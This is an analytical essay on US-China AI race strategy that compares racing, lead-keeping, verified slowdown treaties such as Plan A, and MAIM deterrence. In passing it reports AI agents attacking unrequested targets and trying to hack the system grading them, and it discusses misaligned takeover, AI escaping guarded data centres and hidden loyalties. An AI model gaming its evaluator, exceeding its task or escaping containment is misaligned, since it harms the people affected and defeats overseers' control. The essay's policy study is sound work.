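The table shows why people who want to race talk so much about the Chinese government. To favor racing, someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be bad but bearable needs to be almost certain that China would go on alone. Even someone who thinks it would be as bad as losing control of AI needs to put the chance at more than a third. Because of the security dilemma, that chance depends partly on what the United States does.

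The most direct objection is that the winner might not control what it has built. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he questions the assumption that the United States would still be in charge of AI if it became so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer mattered. In the example, if racing raised the chance of a loss of control to 50% and nothing else changed, the expected harm from racing would be 55, and holding back would be better whatever China did.

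Aschenbrenner replies that alignment is solvable if the leader works on it seriously. He could add that American restraint would not remove the danger if China carried on, because the accident could happen in a Chinese laboratory instead. That is a fair answer if China really would carry on and racing does not make the accident much more likely. Trump's reply, that the feared events will not happen, became harder to defend in the summer of 2026. Amodei recounts that a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system grading them. The damage was small, but the agents behaved as the warnings had described.

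### Could faster progress be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that speed might reduce the danger of war. Her chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) starts from the security dilemma, which is worst when states cannot tell what a rival can do or intends. Unlike nuclear missiles, which a rival can count, progress in AI is hidden in code, datasets and private data centres. During a long approach to AGI, each government could therefore imagine that the other was about to pull ahead and might feel it had to act first. A quicker approach, if rivals could watch it, would leave less time for such mistakes.

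Kreps also thinks AGI could make crises easier to manage. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could simulate how its rival would interpret the move and how the blockade would affect the economy at home. The United States and China would keep their own systems but could agree on common ways to test them and report the results. If the two countries' forecasts began to converge, each would be less likely to misread the other. Kreps does not expect either country to publish everything, but she thinks rivals could learn enough from published test results, compute tracking and data centres' energy use. So she favours moving fast while letting others observe, and rejects the idea of AGI as a secret weapon for whichever country builds it first.

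That kind of openness is difficult in a race. Kreps acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage, and she suggests small steps that each side can check. Her historical example also supports her less than it seems to. She describes 1945 to 1962 as a period of deep uncertainty, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, before the Korean War and long before the Cuban missile crisis, so the two countries misjudged each other even when both had the technology.

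Her argument also depends on her assumption that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long, murky period to shorten. If AGI is only two years away, little of that period remains, and going faster would mainly take away the time governments need to arrange the openness she wants. Miles Brundage, who wrote another chapter of the same collection, expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks the speed itself is dangerous because competitors in a hurry cut corners.

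### Holding a wide lead

Amodei's plan for staying ahead began with a coalition of democracies, which he proposed in October 2024 and called an "entente". The coalition would deny chips to its adversaries and use AI to build a military advantage. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the central passage, in which military superiority is the stick and a share in the benefits of AI is the carrot for countries that support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this bargain to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. He hoped the coalition would grow until its worst adversaries were so isolated that they preferred to accept the same bargain.

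In early 2025, after DeepSeek surprised many people with a strong and cheap model, Amodei explained why he did not think parity between the United States and China would be stable. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his comparison of two outcomes. If China could get millions of advanced chips, both countries would have very powerful AI. China could then probably devote more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its huge industrial base, take the lead in everything else. If it could not get them, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time. Anthropic took the same position around the Paris AI summit that February, calling for democracies to lead in AI and to stop authoritarian states from using it to dominate the world militarily.

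This resembles racing to win, but Amodei told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, that he wanted the lead to give the United States time to work on safety. If it was two years ahead, it might spend six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, it would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate, and it would have no good options. He added that his approach might prove futile.

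Amodei preferred export controls to pure acceleration for the same reason. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for the safety work that the lead was supposed to allow, while holding the rival back extends the lead without the need to hurry. For this to work, the controls must be effective in practice, and China must tolerate them without doing something worse.

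At that time Amodei did not think the evidence of danger was nearly strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause. He told people who wanted a pause that their most important task was to produce such evidence, and he expected to learn a great deal within a year and a half. In September 2026, about nineteen months later, he announced that he had changed his mind about the pace. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

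Amodei does not regret opposing a pause in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree, so he thinks researchers would have learned as little from them as psychologists would from experiments on bacteria. Developers can now learn from current models both what works and what goes wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. This is an argument for keeping the lead until late and then using it for that work. But a rival could gain most from a pause at the same stage, when researchers would learn most from it.

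His latest position is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. He still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he wants democratic governments and companies to control the pace together, and the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Trump and Amodei therefore agree about who should lead, but disagree about whether the leader can safely slow down.

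The AI Futures Project calls a more drastic version "burn the lead". Marsh describes it as the plan for a US government that takes the danger seriously but has no strong agreement with China. The government would build a lead of at least a year and develop the most capable AGI that people could still control. It would then use up the lead by having those systems do alignment research. To get that far, it would work with any AGI project willing to cooperate and sabotage any that refused, including Chinese ones. Amodei leaves the work to companies under common rules, but in this plan the state directs it and might take control of much of the country's compute.

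### A twelve-month lead

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, and Chinese spies steal the weights of an American model that is 9 months behind the newest one. The theft cuts the American lead to 9 months. If the United States then pauses development for 6 months to work on safety while China continues at its usual pace, the lead shrinks to 3 months.

| Lead at the start (months) | Lost to theft | Spent on safety | Lead left |
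|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | −3 (China is ahead) |

Three months is a narrow margin. If the safety work took four months longer than planned, China would be in front before that work was finished. The example also favors the leader by assuming that the stolen model does not help China do research. If the model made Chinese researchers one and a half times as fast, they would cover the remaining 9 months of ground in 6, and the two countries would be level when the pause ended. If the spies had taken the newest model, nearly all of the lead would have disappeared at once, although China would still need enough compute to run the model widely. Brundage warns in Kreps and colleagues that the leading companies are far from ready to keep out sophisticated state attackers. For anyone who plans to use a lead for safety work, good security may be as valuable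 as several months of faster research.

Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories keep up partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. If so, an American pause would also slow China down, because there would be no better American models to copy. A 6-month pause might then shorten the American lead by only 4 months. Anthropic also claims that Chinese companies would overtake a leader who slowed down. The two claims partly conflict, because a company that relies on copying can catch up with the leader much more easily than it can pass it.

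In September Amodei asked for an extra year or two for safety, which is far more time than a modest lead can provide. Slowing down uses up the lead just as stopping does. If the United States worked at half its normal pace for two years, it would gain a year for safety, but a rival that kept up its own pace would gain a year on it. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and hoped that better controls could extend this to between 12 and 24 months. Because a lead of several months is too short, either it has to grow a great deal first or China has to slow down too, which makes Amodei's call for talks with Beijing important.

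### Will the leader stop?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that Amodei's strategy is against America's own security interests. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a coalition that rushes to build it first is heading for a loss of control. Amodei can reply that he wants the lead so that there is time to work on control before it is too late. That reply holds only if the leader stops development when that work requires it.

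In September 2026, the United States was ahead and the heads of leading companies wanted to slow down, but the president refused and gave the lead as his reason. This was discouraging, because a lead is supposed to allow caution. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead can always find a reason to wait until its lead is a little wider. Amodei himself had called the argument that China would jump ahead of a slower United States "absolutely correct". Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing. Anthropic expects that lead to give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but does not specify how much of the lead they should give up for safety.

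The companies could act without the government. According to ABC13 Houston, David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told Amodei and the others that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition pushes companies to take risks, but does not think the company now winning the race should decide how fast everyone goes. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. It has also committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. These are real sacrifices, but stopping for six months while competitors carry on would be a much larger one.

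Amodei's better answer is legislation. He told ChinaTalk that one law can bind every company in a country, but that no such law can bind both the United States and China. The legislation he proposed in November 2026 would require companies to assess their risks and submit to tests and audits, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. This answers Sacks's challenge fairly well. A company that stopped alone might lose its business to a less careful one, but if every American company had to slow down at the same time, none would lose customers to another. Legislation does not overcome Trump's refusal, because the government that would have to pass and enforce the law fears losing to China. The White House has since encouraged companies to accept outside evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Those measures could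 help officials notice that a pause was necessary, but someone would still have to order it.

The "burn the lead" plan commits the government to the pause from the beginning, which makes the pause more likely to happen. But it also greatly concentrates power. Marsh expects leaders with that power to find it easier to claim that they need exclusive access to the best models for strategic reasons, and that openness would slow the country down. The plan also depends on China not reacting. Bauschard asks how China would respond to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants the United States to have, and that question is more pressing because the plan involves sabotaging Chinese laboratories.

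Marsh does not see a good way for such a race to end, even if the alignment research goes well. The United States could use its AI to impose its will on China and the rest of the world. It could also hand control to superhuman systems before it knew whether they were aligned. China might foresee either outcome and escalate, risking a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal, though it would be harder to verify by then. Marsh would still choose this plan over leaving the race to private companies, but would much prefer a deal at the start.

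## The case for agreeing not to race

Warnings about superintelligence do little to persuade people who think alignment is manageable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) therefore accepts, for the sake of argument, race supporters' belief that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It concludes that anyone who believes this has good reason not to race.

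### The Manhattan Trap

The argument for racing has two premises. The first is that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other military, including those with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do. Coming second would be bearable if the first premise were false, and the United States might have nobody to race against if the second were. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both premises are true, a race is likely to lead to war, loss of control over the AI, or the end of liberal democracy, and a country would have to avoid all three to win.

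A race could lead to war, because China's government would see an American superintelligence as a threat to its survival and might use force to stop it. Katzke and Futerman find only three situations in which the United States could race without much risk of war. China might not realise how much superintelligence matters, but then it would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project's secrets leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

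A wide American lead would disappear if Chinese spies could steal the work behind it, but guarding that work well enough to stop them would give China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the first premise makes a loss of control both worse and more likely, though they do not estimate how likely it is. It would be worse because a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, such as an intelligence explosion. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up with projects of their own. A sudden leap would leave very little time to check whether existing methods of control still work.

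That reasoning is sound, but it shows only that someone who expects a sudden leap should worry more about control than someone who expects slow progress. How much more depends on how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner expected a leap and still thought alignment was solvable.

The people who controlled the system could threaten democracy. A company head, a project director or a group of security officials with power over foreign armies would also have power over their fellow citizens, and could stage a coup far more easily. A racing project would also be fast and secret, leaving Congress and the public little say in it. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance if the United States stayed a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. A supporter of racing can reply that dictatorship is only a risk in the United States, whereas China already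 has one-party rule. That is fair, but it means an American victory would make democracy more likely to survive without guaranteeing it.

The argument applies to a race for superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without joining such a race. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, or to a new Manhattan Project, than to a policy of selling American AI to as many countries as possible.

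### Other ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues add that the United States could lose. They say little about this except that at most one country can win, but two of their other claims make it more worrying. They think a developer willing to ignore safety might arrive first, which would put a careful United States at a disadvantage. They also doubt that China is racing yet. Suppose the United States would win three races out of four. If China joined only because the United States did, American policy would have created the one-in-four chance of a Chinese victory, whereas that chance would already have existed if China was racing anyway.

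A race could also lead to war even if no one decides to attack a laboratory. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that was falling behind might let machines make launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, two governments might each go to war expecting to win.

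Two of the same authors had already made a longer case against racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, focus on the hope that alignment research will make a race safe. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- Misaligned AI takes over.
- A small group uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
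- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over so much to AI systems that they lose control, even though each system does what its users intend.

Solving alignment would remove only the first danger. Suppose each danger has a 5% chance of happening, independently of the others. The chance that at least one happens is about 23%, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 19%. The real dangers are not fully independent, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that solving alignment could make misuse more likely, since a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys.

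Addressing the other four dangers requires laws, treaties and changes in how people use AI, which take time no matter how clever the models are. Racing also makes alignment research less useful. Much of that research involves testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and finding a problem does little good if the race keeps the developer from stopping.

A slower pace would give researchers longer to study each model, though supporters of racing answer that it would also delay alignment research, which needs advanced models to study. If racing doubled the speed of progress, researchers who would have had a year to learn from the most advanced model would have only six months before they had to deal with a more capable one.

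### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Even if a race is bad for everyone, each country might do better by racing, whatever the other does. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, and many supporters of racing think it makes a race inevitable. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are instead in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will.

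The table compares the numbers they use with those of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Each number shows how good an outcome is for one country, and numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
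| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, racing is still better if the rival races (1 against 0), but holding back is much better if the rival does too (10 against 2). If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they think an agreement could work without perfect verification.

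Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma, then lower the value of a two-sided race because of its dangers. They also lower the value of racing alone, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with their numbers, a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains by racing if its rival races, so a country with even the slightest distrust of its rival would still do better to race.

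Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that one country's choice affects the other's. Suppose there is a 70% chance that China would hold back if the United States did, but only a 20% chance if the United States raced. With the same numbers, restraint is worth 2.1 to the United States and racing only 1.4. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they think no government could be certain of that.

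The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set it at only 2, because the winner would still face war, loss of control and political upheaval. If the value were 9, the trust needed for restraint would rise from 11% to 50%. At 10 or above, no amount of trust would be enough.

Rulers may also value victory more than their citizens do. China's leaders would lose nothing if liberal democracy ended, and a US president who expected to command the winning system might not mind much either. Losing control of AI, however, would threaten both governments, so that risk gives them a better basis for an agreement than the danger to democracy does.

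Fear of extinction is still not enough to make a government stop. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers as bad as losing control. It goes ahead because the first risk is smaller. An agreement would change its decision only if it reduced the chance of China going ahead to below 10%.

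### Three proposed agreements

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its scenario, called Plan A, describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it predicts will happen. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that lets both countries take time over safety without fearing that the other will race ahead.

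The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a global convention in a paper that Forethought dates to January 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025.

| | Plan A | MacAskill's convention | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and China, then other countries with major AI programmes or a part in making chips | The United States, then any country that also pauses | A coalition led by the United States and China |
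| What it limits | New training at first, then how capable AI may become | Frontier development during the pause, then whatever the convention agrees | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
| How long | About a decade | One month, which members can extend | Until development can go ahead safely |
| How it ends | AI that people have good reason to trust helps to build superintelligence, around 2040 | New treaties replace the pause | Members decide that the danger has passed |

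In the Plan A scenario, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. In the first year, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), both countries declare where their AI chips are and pause all new training, but people can keep using existing models. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles: take as long as safety requires, publish almost all AI research, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible.

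Each government regulates its own companies, and the two raise the limit on AI's abilities together. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they pause again. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this pause is meant to let huge numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres. People would not have to trust them fully, because the data centres would be built to hold them even if they tried to escape.

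Life under this slowdown would still change very fast. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and everyone receives an income from fees on chips and robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in a podcast interview about the plan that he would let the pause continue if alignment was still unsolved in 2040 (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

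MacAskill proposes a much smaller initial commitment. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for a month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning. Countries that also paused could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Waiting for the explosion to begin would give governments clearer evidence of the danger and better AI to advise them. But the plan depends on the leader being well over a month ahead, and MacAskill concedes that a month's pause might be too long if the lead was only a few months.

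A month is very little time to settle so much, although delegates could do most of the drafting beforehand. The timing is also difficult, because an explosion that took only a few weeks might be nearly over before the delegates met. Experts could already disagree in late 2026 about whether the explosion has begun, since METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed.

MIRI's treaty would stop the most advanced AI work with no set date for resuming it, but leave today's AI applications in use. The AI Futures Project includes a similar option, Plan S, for "shut it all down". In replies to critics, its team said that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. Plans S and A differ mainly on whether to keep building towards superintelligence during the delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the people behind Plan A think superintelligence is impossible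 to prevent but possible to slow down.

### Ranking the plans

Marsh preferred an early deal over "burn the lead", but was ranking an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's plans, and the names have since changed. Marsh's "burn the lead" is closest to the current Plan B, which relies on sabotaging China. In *AI 2040*, "burn the lead" is Plan C, in which one company uses part of its own lead to work on safety.

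Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, estimated how well each plan would go if the United States tried it from early 2029. The table shows his figures as Hamamoto gives them. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that the plan happens |
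|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulation at home | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Plan A ranks first because it gives people the most time and lets outsiders see how companies train their models. Plan B might also gain time, but the authors think it carries a high risk of war and gives the president too much power. They also fear that a government could adopt the sabotage without the slowdown. Marsh thinks it extremely likely that under Plan D at least one company would rush to build a misaligned superintelligence.

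Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, roughly half the chance implied by Lifland's figure for takeover. They also report slightly better odds that the plan happens, at 5–20%.

Lifland estimates that moving from Plan D to Plan C raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 percentage points but adds only about five weeks. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the leading company taking more care. If he is right, a good deal of safety is available without China's agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects such regulation to slow China as well, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American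 progress.

### Could a cheat win everything?

The most serious objection is that one country could keep the agreement while the other secretly built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rational government would not want to cheat, because it could lose control of the superintelligence even if its secret project succeeded. That is reassuring only if both governments think alignment is hard. A government that trusted its own engineers might consider a secret project safer than an open race, because no competitor would be pressuring it to hurry.

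Plan A therefore assumes that China will cheat if it can, and tries to make cheating too slow to work. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof. Alexander reports that a project with 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. By then, if all went well, the open projects would have finished their work.

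That estimate holds only if the secret project does not find much better algorithms. Plan A would limit progress in algorithms and let computing power grow instead, because a secret project can obtain leaked ideas more easily than chips. A critic asked what would stop the project from rediscovering the forbidden methods. Another critic, who wants to ban the spread of new AI research altogether, fears that someone will find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then no longer be enough.

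More compute creates a different problem if the deal collapses, because a renewed race would be even faster than the one the deal had prevented. Tom Davidson, who also studies intelligence explosions, calls the added compute "dry tinder". Kokotajlo expects that after a few years of Plan A the world might have ten or a hundred times as much compute as when the deal began.

In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, each within reach of the other side's forces. If the deal failed, both countries would lose the hardware without having to bomb each other's territory. It is hard to imagine either government putting its most valuable machines there. A simpler version of Plan A would limit compute instead of algorithms. This would leave less compute to fuel a race if the deal failed, but a hidden stock of chips would be a larger share of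 the total, and better algorithms would make that stock more dangerous.

### The costs of delay

A slowdown also postpones economic growth and medical discoveries, so some people will die of diseases that faster AI progress might have cured. The world would also keep facing dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If those dangers carry a combined 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year that AI could remove, a ten-year delay would add about 5 percentage points of risk. That is much less than the 47-point difference between Plan A and Plan D in Lifland's estimates, but it would outweigh the benefit of a slowdown for someone who thinks alignment will probably be easy.

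Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten accepts that delay has drawbacks and argues that it should not last forever. Arms agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. A long delay would also give a secret project more time to catch up. Chips and algorithms would improve until a university could train a dangerous system, and no government could then be sure that nobody was doing so. Alexander therefore favours a delay of a decade or two.

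Supporters of a longer halt answer that ten years may not be enough to solve alignment. One of them suggested using the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology. Kokotajlo doubted that this could happen on a large scale within 30 years, and worried that smarter people might build superintelligence sooner. He hopes ten years would be enough if AI did most of the research, but thinks it would probably be too short for human researchers working alone.

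### Who would hold the power?

An authority strong enough to stop superintelligence might also be strong enough to oppress people. Plan A partly avoids this risk by leaving regulation to national governments. Rodriguez and Cox report that no single regulator would govern the whole world, and each country would be able to check what the others were doing. Publishing the research would also make it harder for a company or a president to train AI with secret loyalties.

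But the United States and China would still control nearly all advanced chips, and Alexander describes the other members as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The other members' companies would depend on limits set by two foreign governments. MacAskill's convention has a similar weakness, since he expects the United States to have the final say. Smaller countries might still prefer either arrangement to a race in which they had no influence.

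A ban on research would intrude further into people's lives, because a government would have to watch what scientists studied and told one another. Kokotajlo's team is open to such restrictions with enough political support, but warns that they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement thought a government that took the danger seriously would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands, which would give the president much of the power that Plan A is meant to spread.

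Plan A ends with a handover to AI. Around 2040, once people were confident that AI was aligned, they would give it the final say over nuclear weapons to prevent a war or a coup. Elected leaders would still make ordinary policy. Hamamoto notes that the handover would eventually leave humans unable to shut the systems down. A mistake about alignment would then be permanent, so the plan's safety depends on how good the evidence for alignment is at that point.

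### Cooperation without a treaty

Rendall and colleagues also want the United States to do alignment research and share the results, which it could do without a treaty. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Similarly, an American laboratory that found a reliable method of alignment could give it to Chinese developers. Rendall and colleagues think such research might succeed even if every attempt at a treaty failed. As a first step, they recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international discussions of AI safety.

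The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably can also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The United States could more safely share ways of detecting deception by an AI system or containing a dangerous one, because these would do less to improve the system itself.

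## The case for deterrence and resilience

Rivals that cannot agree on a treaty might still hold back for fear of how the other would respond. Katzke and Futerman cited the risk of a Chinese attack as a reason for the United States not to start a superintelligence project. Some strategists think the same risk could keep the peace if both governments understood it well in advance. Others would rather make each country so hard to cripple that neither gains much by attacking first or by building superintelligence first.

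### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The strategy based on fear is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt had led the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which either side could still destroy the other after being attacked.

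Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and China has nothing comparable. If the Americans keep control of it, they may be able to dominate China as completely as the Conquistadors dominated the Aztecs. If they lose control, the system threatens China along with everyone else. China's leaders would have reason to act in either case, and American promises would not reassure them much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, makes the same point about Russia, which would not feel safe just because the United States promised to use superintelligence peacefully.

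China would also have the means to interfere. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because of their size and heat. Most laboratories have weak security, and the best chips come through a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. China could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder measures would show it was serious while giving the United States time to back down.

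The main trigger would be fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". Thousands of AI systems would design their successors with almost no human involvement, which could set off an intelligence explosion. AI that only assists human researchers would not be a trigger. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. American leaders who expected disruption would have little to gain by starting a recursion, and Chinese leaders would face the same threat if China were ahead.

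This kind of attack comes before the other side has done any harm, unlike nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. MAIM differs from the AI Futures Project's Plan B, in which the United States sabotages Chinese projects to stay ahead. Under MAIM, each country can stop the other, and ideally neither has to. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the stand-off would lead to agreed inspections, because neither government would accept a halt that it could not check and enforce.

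MAIM works only while both countries remain easy to sabotage. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney therefore suggests that a supporter of MAIM should want the United States to build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Such a supporter should also want the United States to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China can see what American laboratories are doing. Supporters of a wide lead, however, want the laboratories to be as secure as possible.

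### Objections to the threat

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected to MAIM in the month it appeared. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is more plausible but does less damage. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have. Developers who discover a sabotaged training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both countries, but he had yet to see it stop either.

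Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence. A country that expected sabotage would have to spend money and time on defences. If the threat applied mainly to automated research, the country might also choose a safer method. These would be real benefits, but two countries that slow each other down equally are still in a close race.

Rehman and colleagues also observed that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If sabotage succeeds 70% of the time, a government that goes ahead still has a 30% chance of getting superintelligence, whereas one that holds back has none. A rival might therefore have to threaten something besides the project to deter a determined government, and Abecassis warns that such threats carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. A better answer comes from Delaney, who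 suggests that a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI. The United States would then give up its project in return for safety from a Chinese one, which is worth much more than nothing.

MAIM's trigger is harder to defend. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear red line and a clear view of an incoming attack, and that the other three are doubtful. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. For example, Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew quickly during 2026, but it is hard to say in which month a rival should have acted.

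A rival would also know much less than Anthropic about the company's progress. Even METR's evaluators, working inside the company, could give only a wide range for how much that progress had sped up, and foreign spies would probably know less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this lack of information its main objection to MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The American commitment to Taiwan, which Abecassis uses to illustrate deterrence, is also imprecise, because the United States does not say exactly how it would respond to an invasion. But everyone would notice an invasion, or a cyberattack that blacked out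 half the country. With automated research, China would have to judge from outside whether the Americans had crossed the line, so it might attack on a false alarm or miss a real violation.

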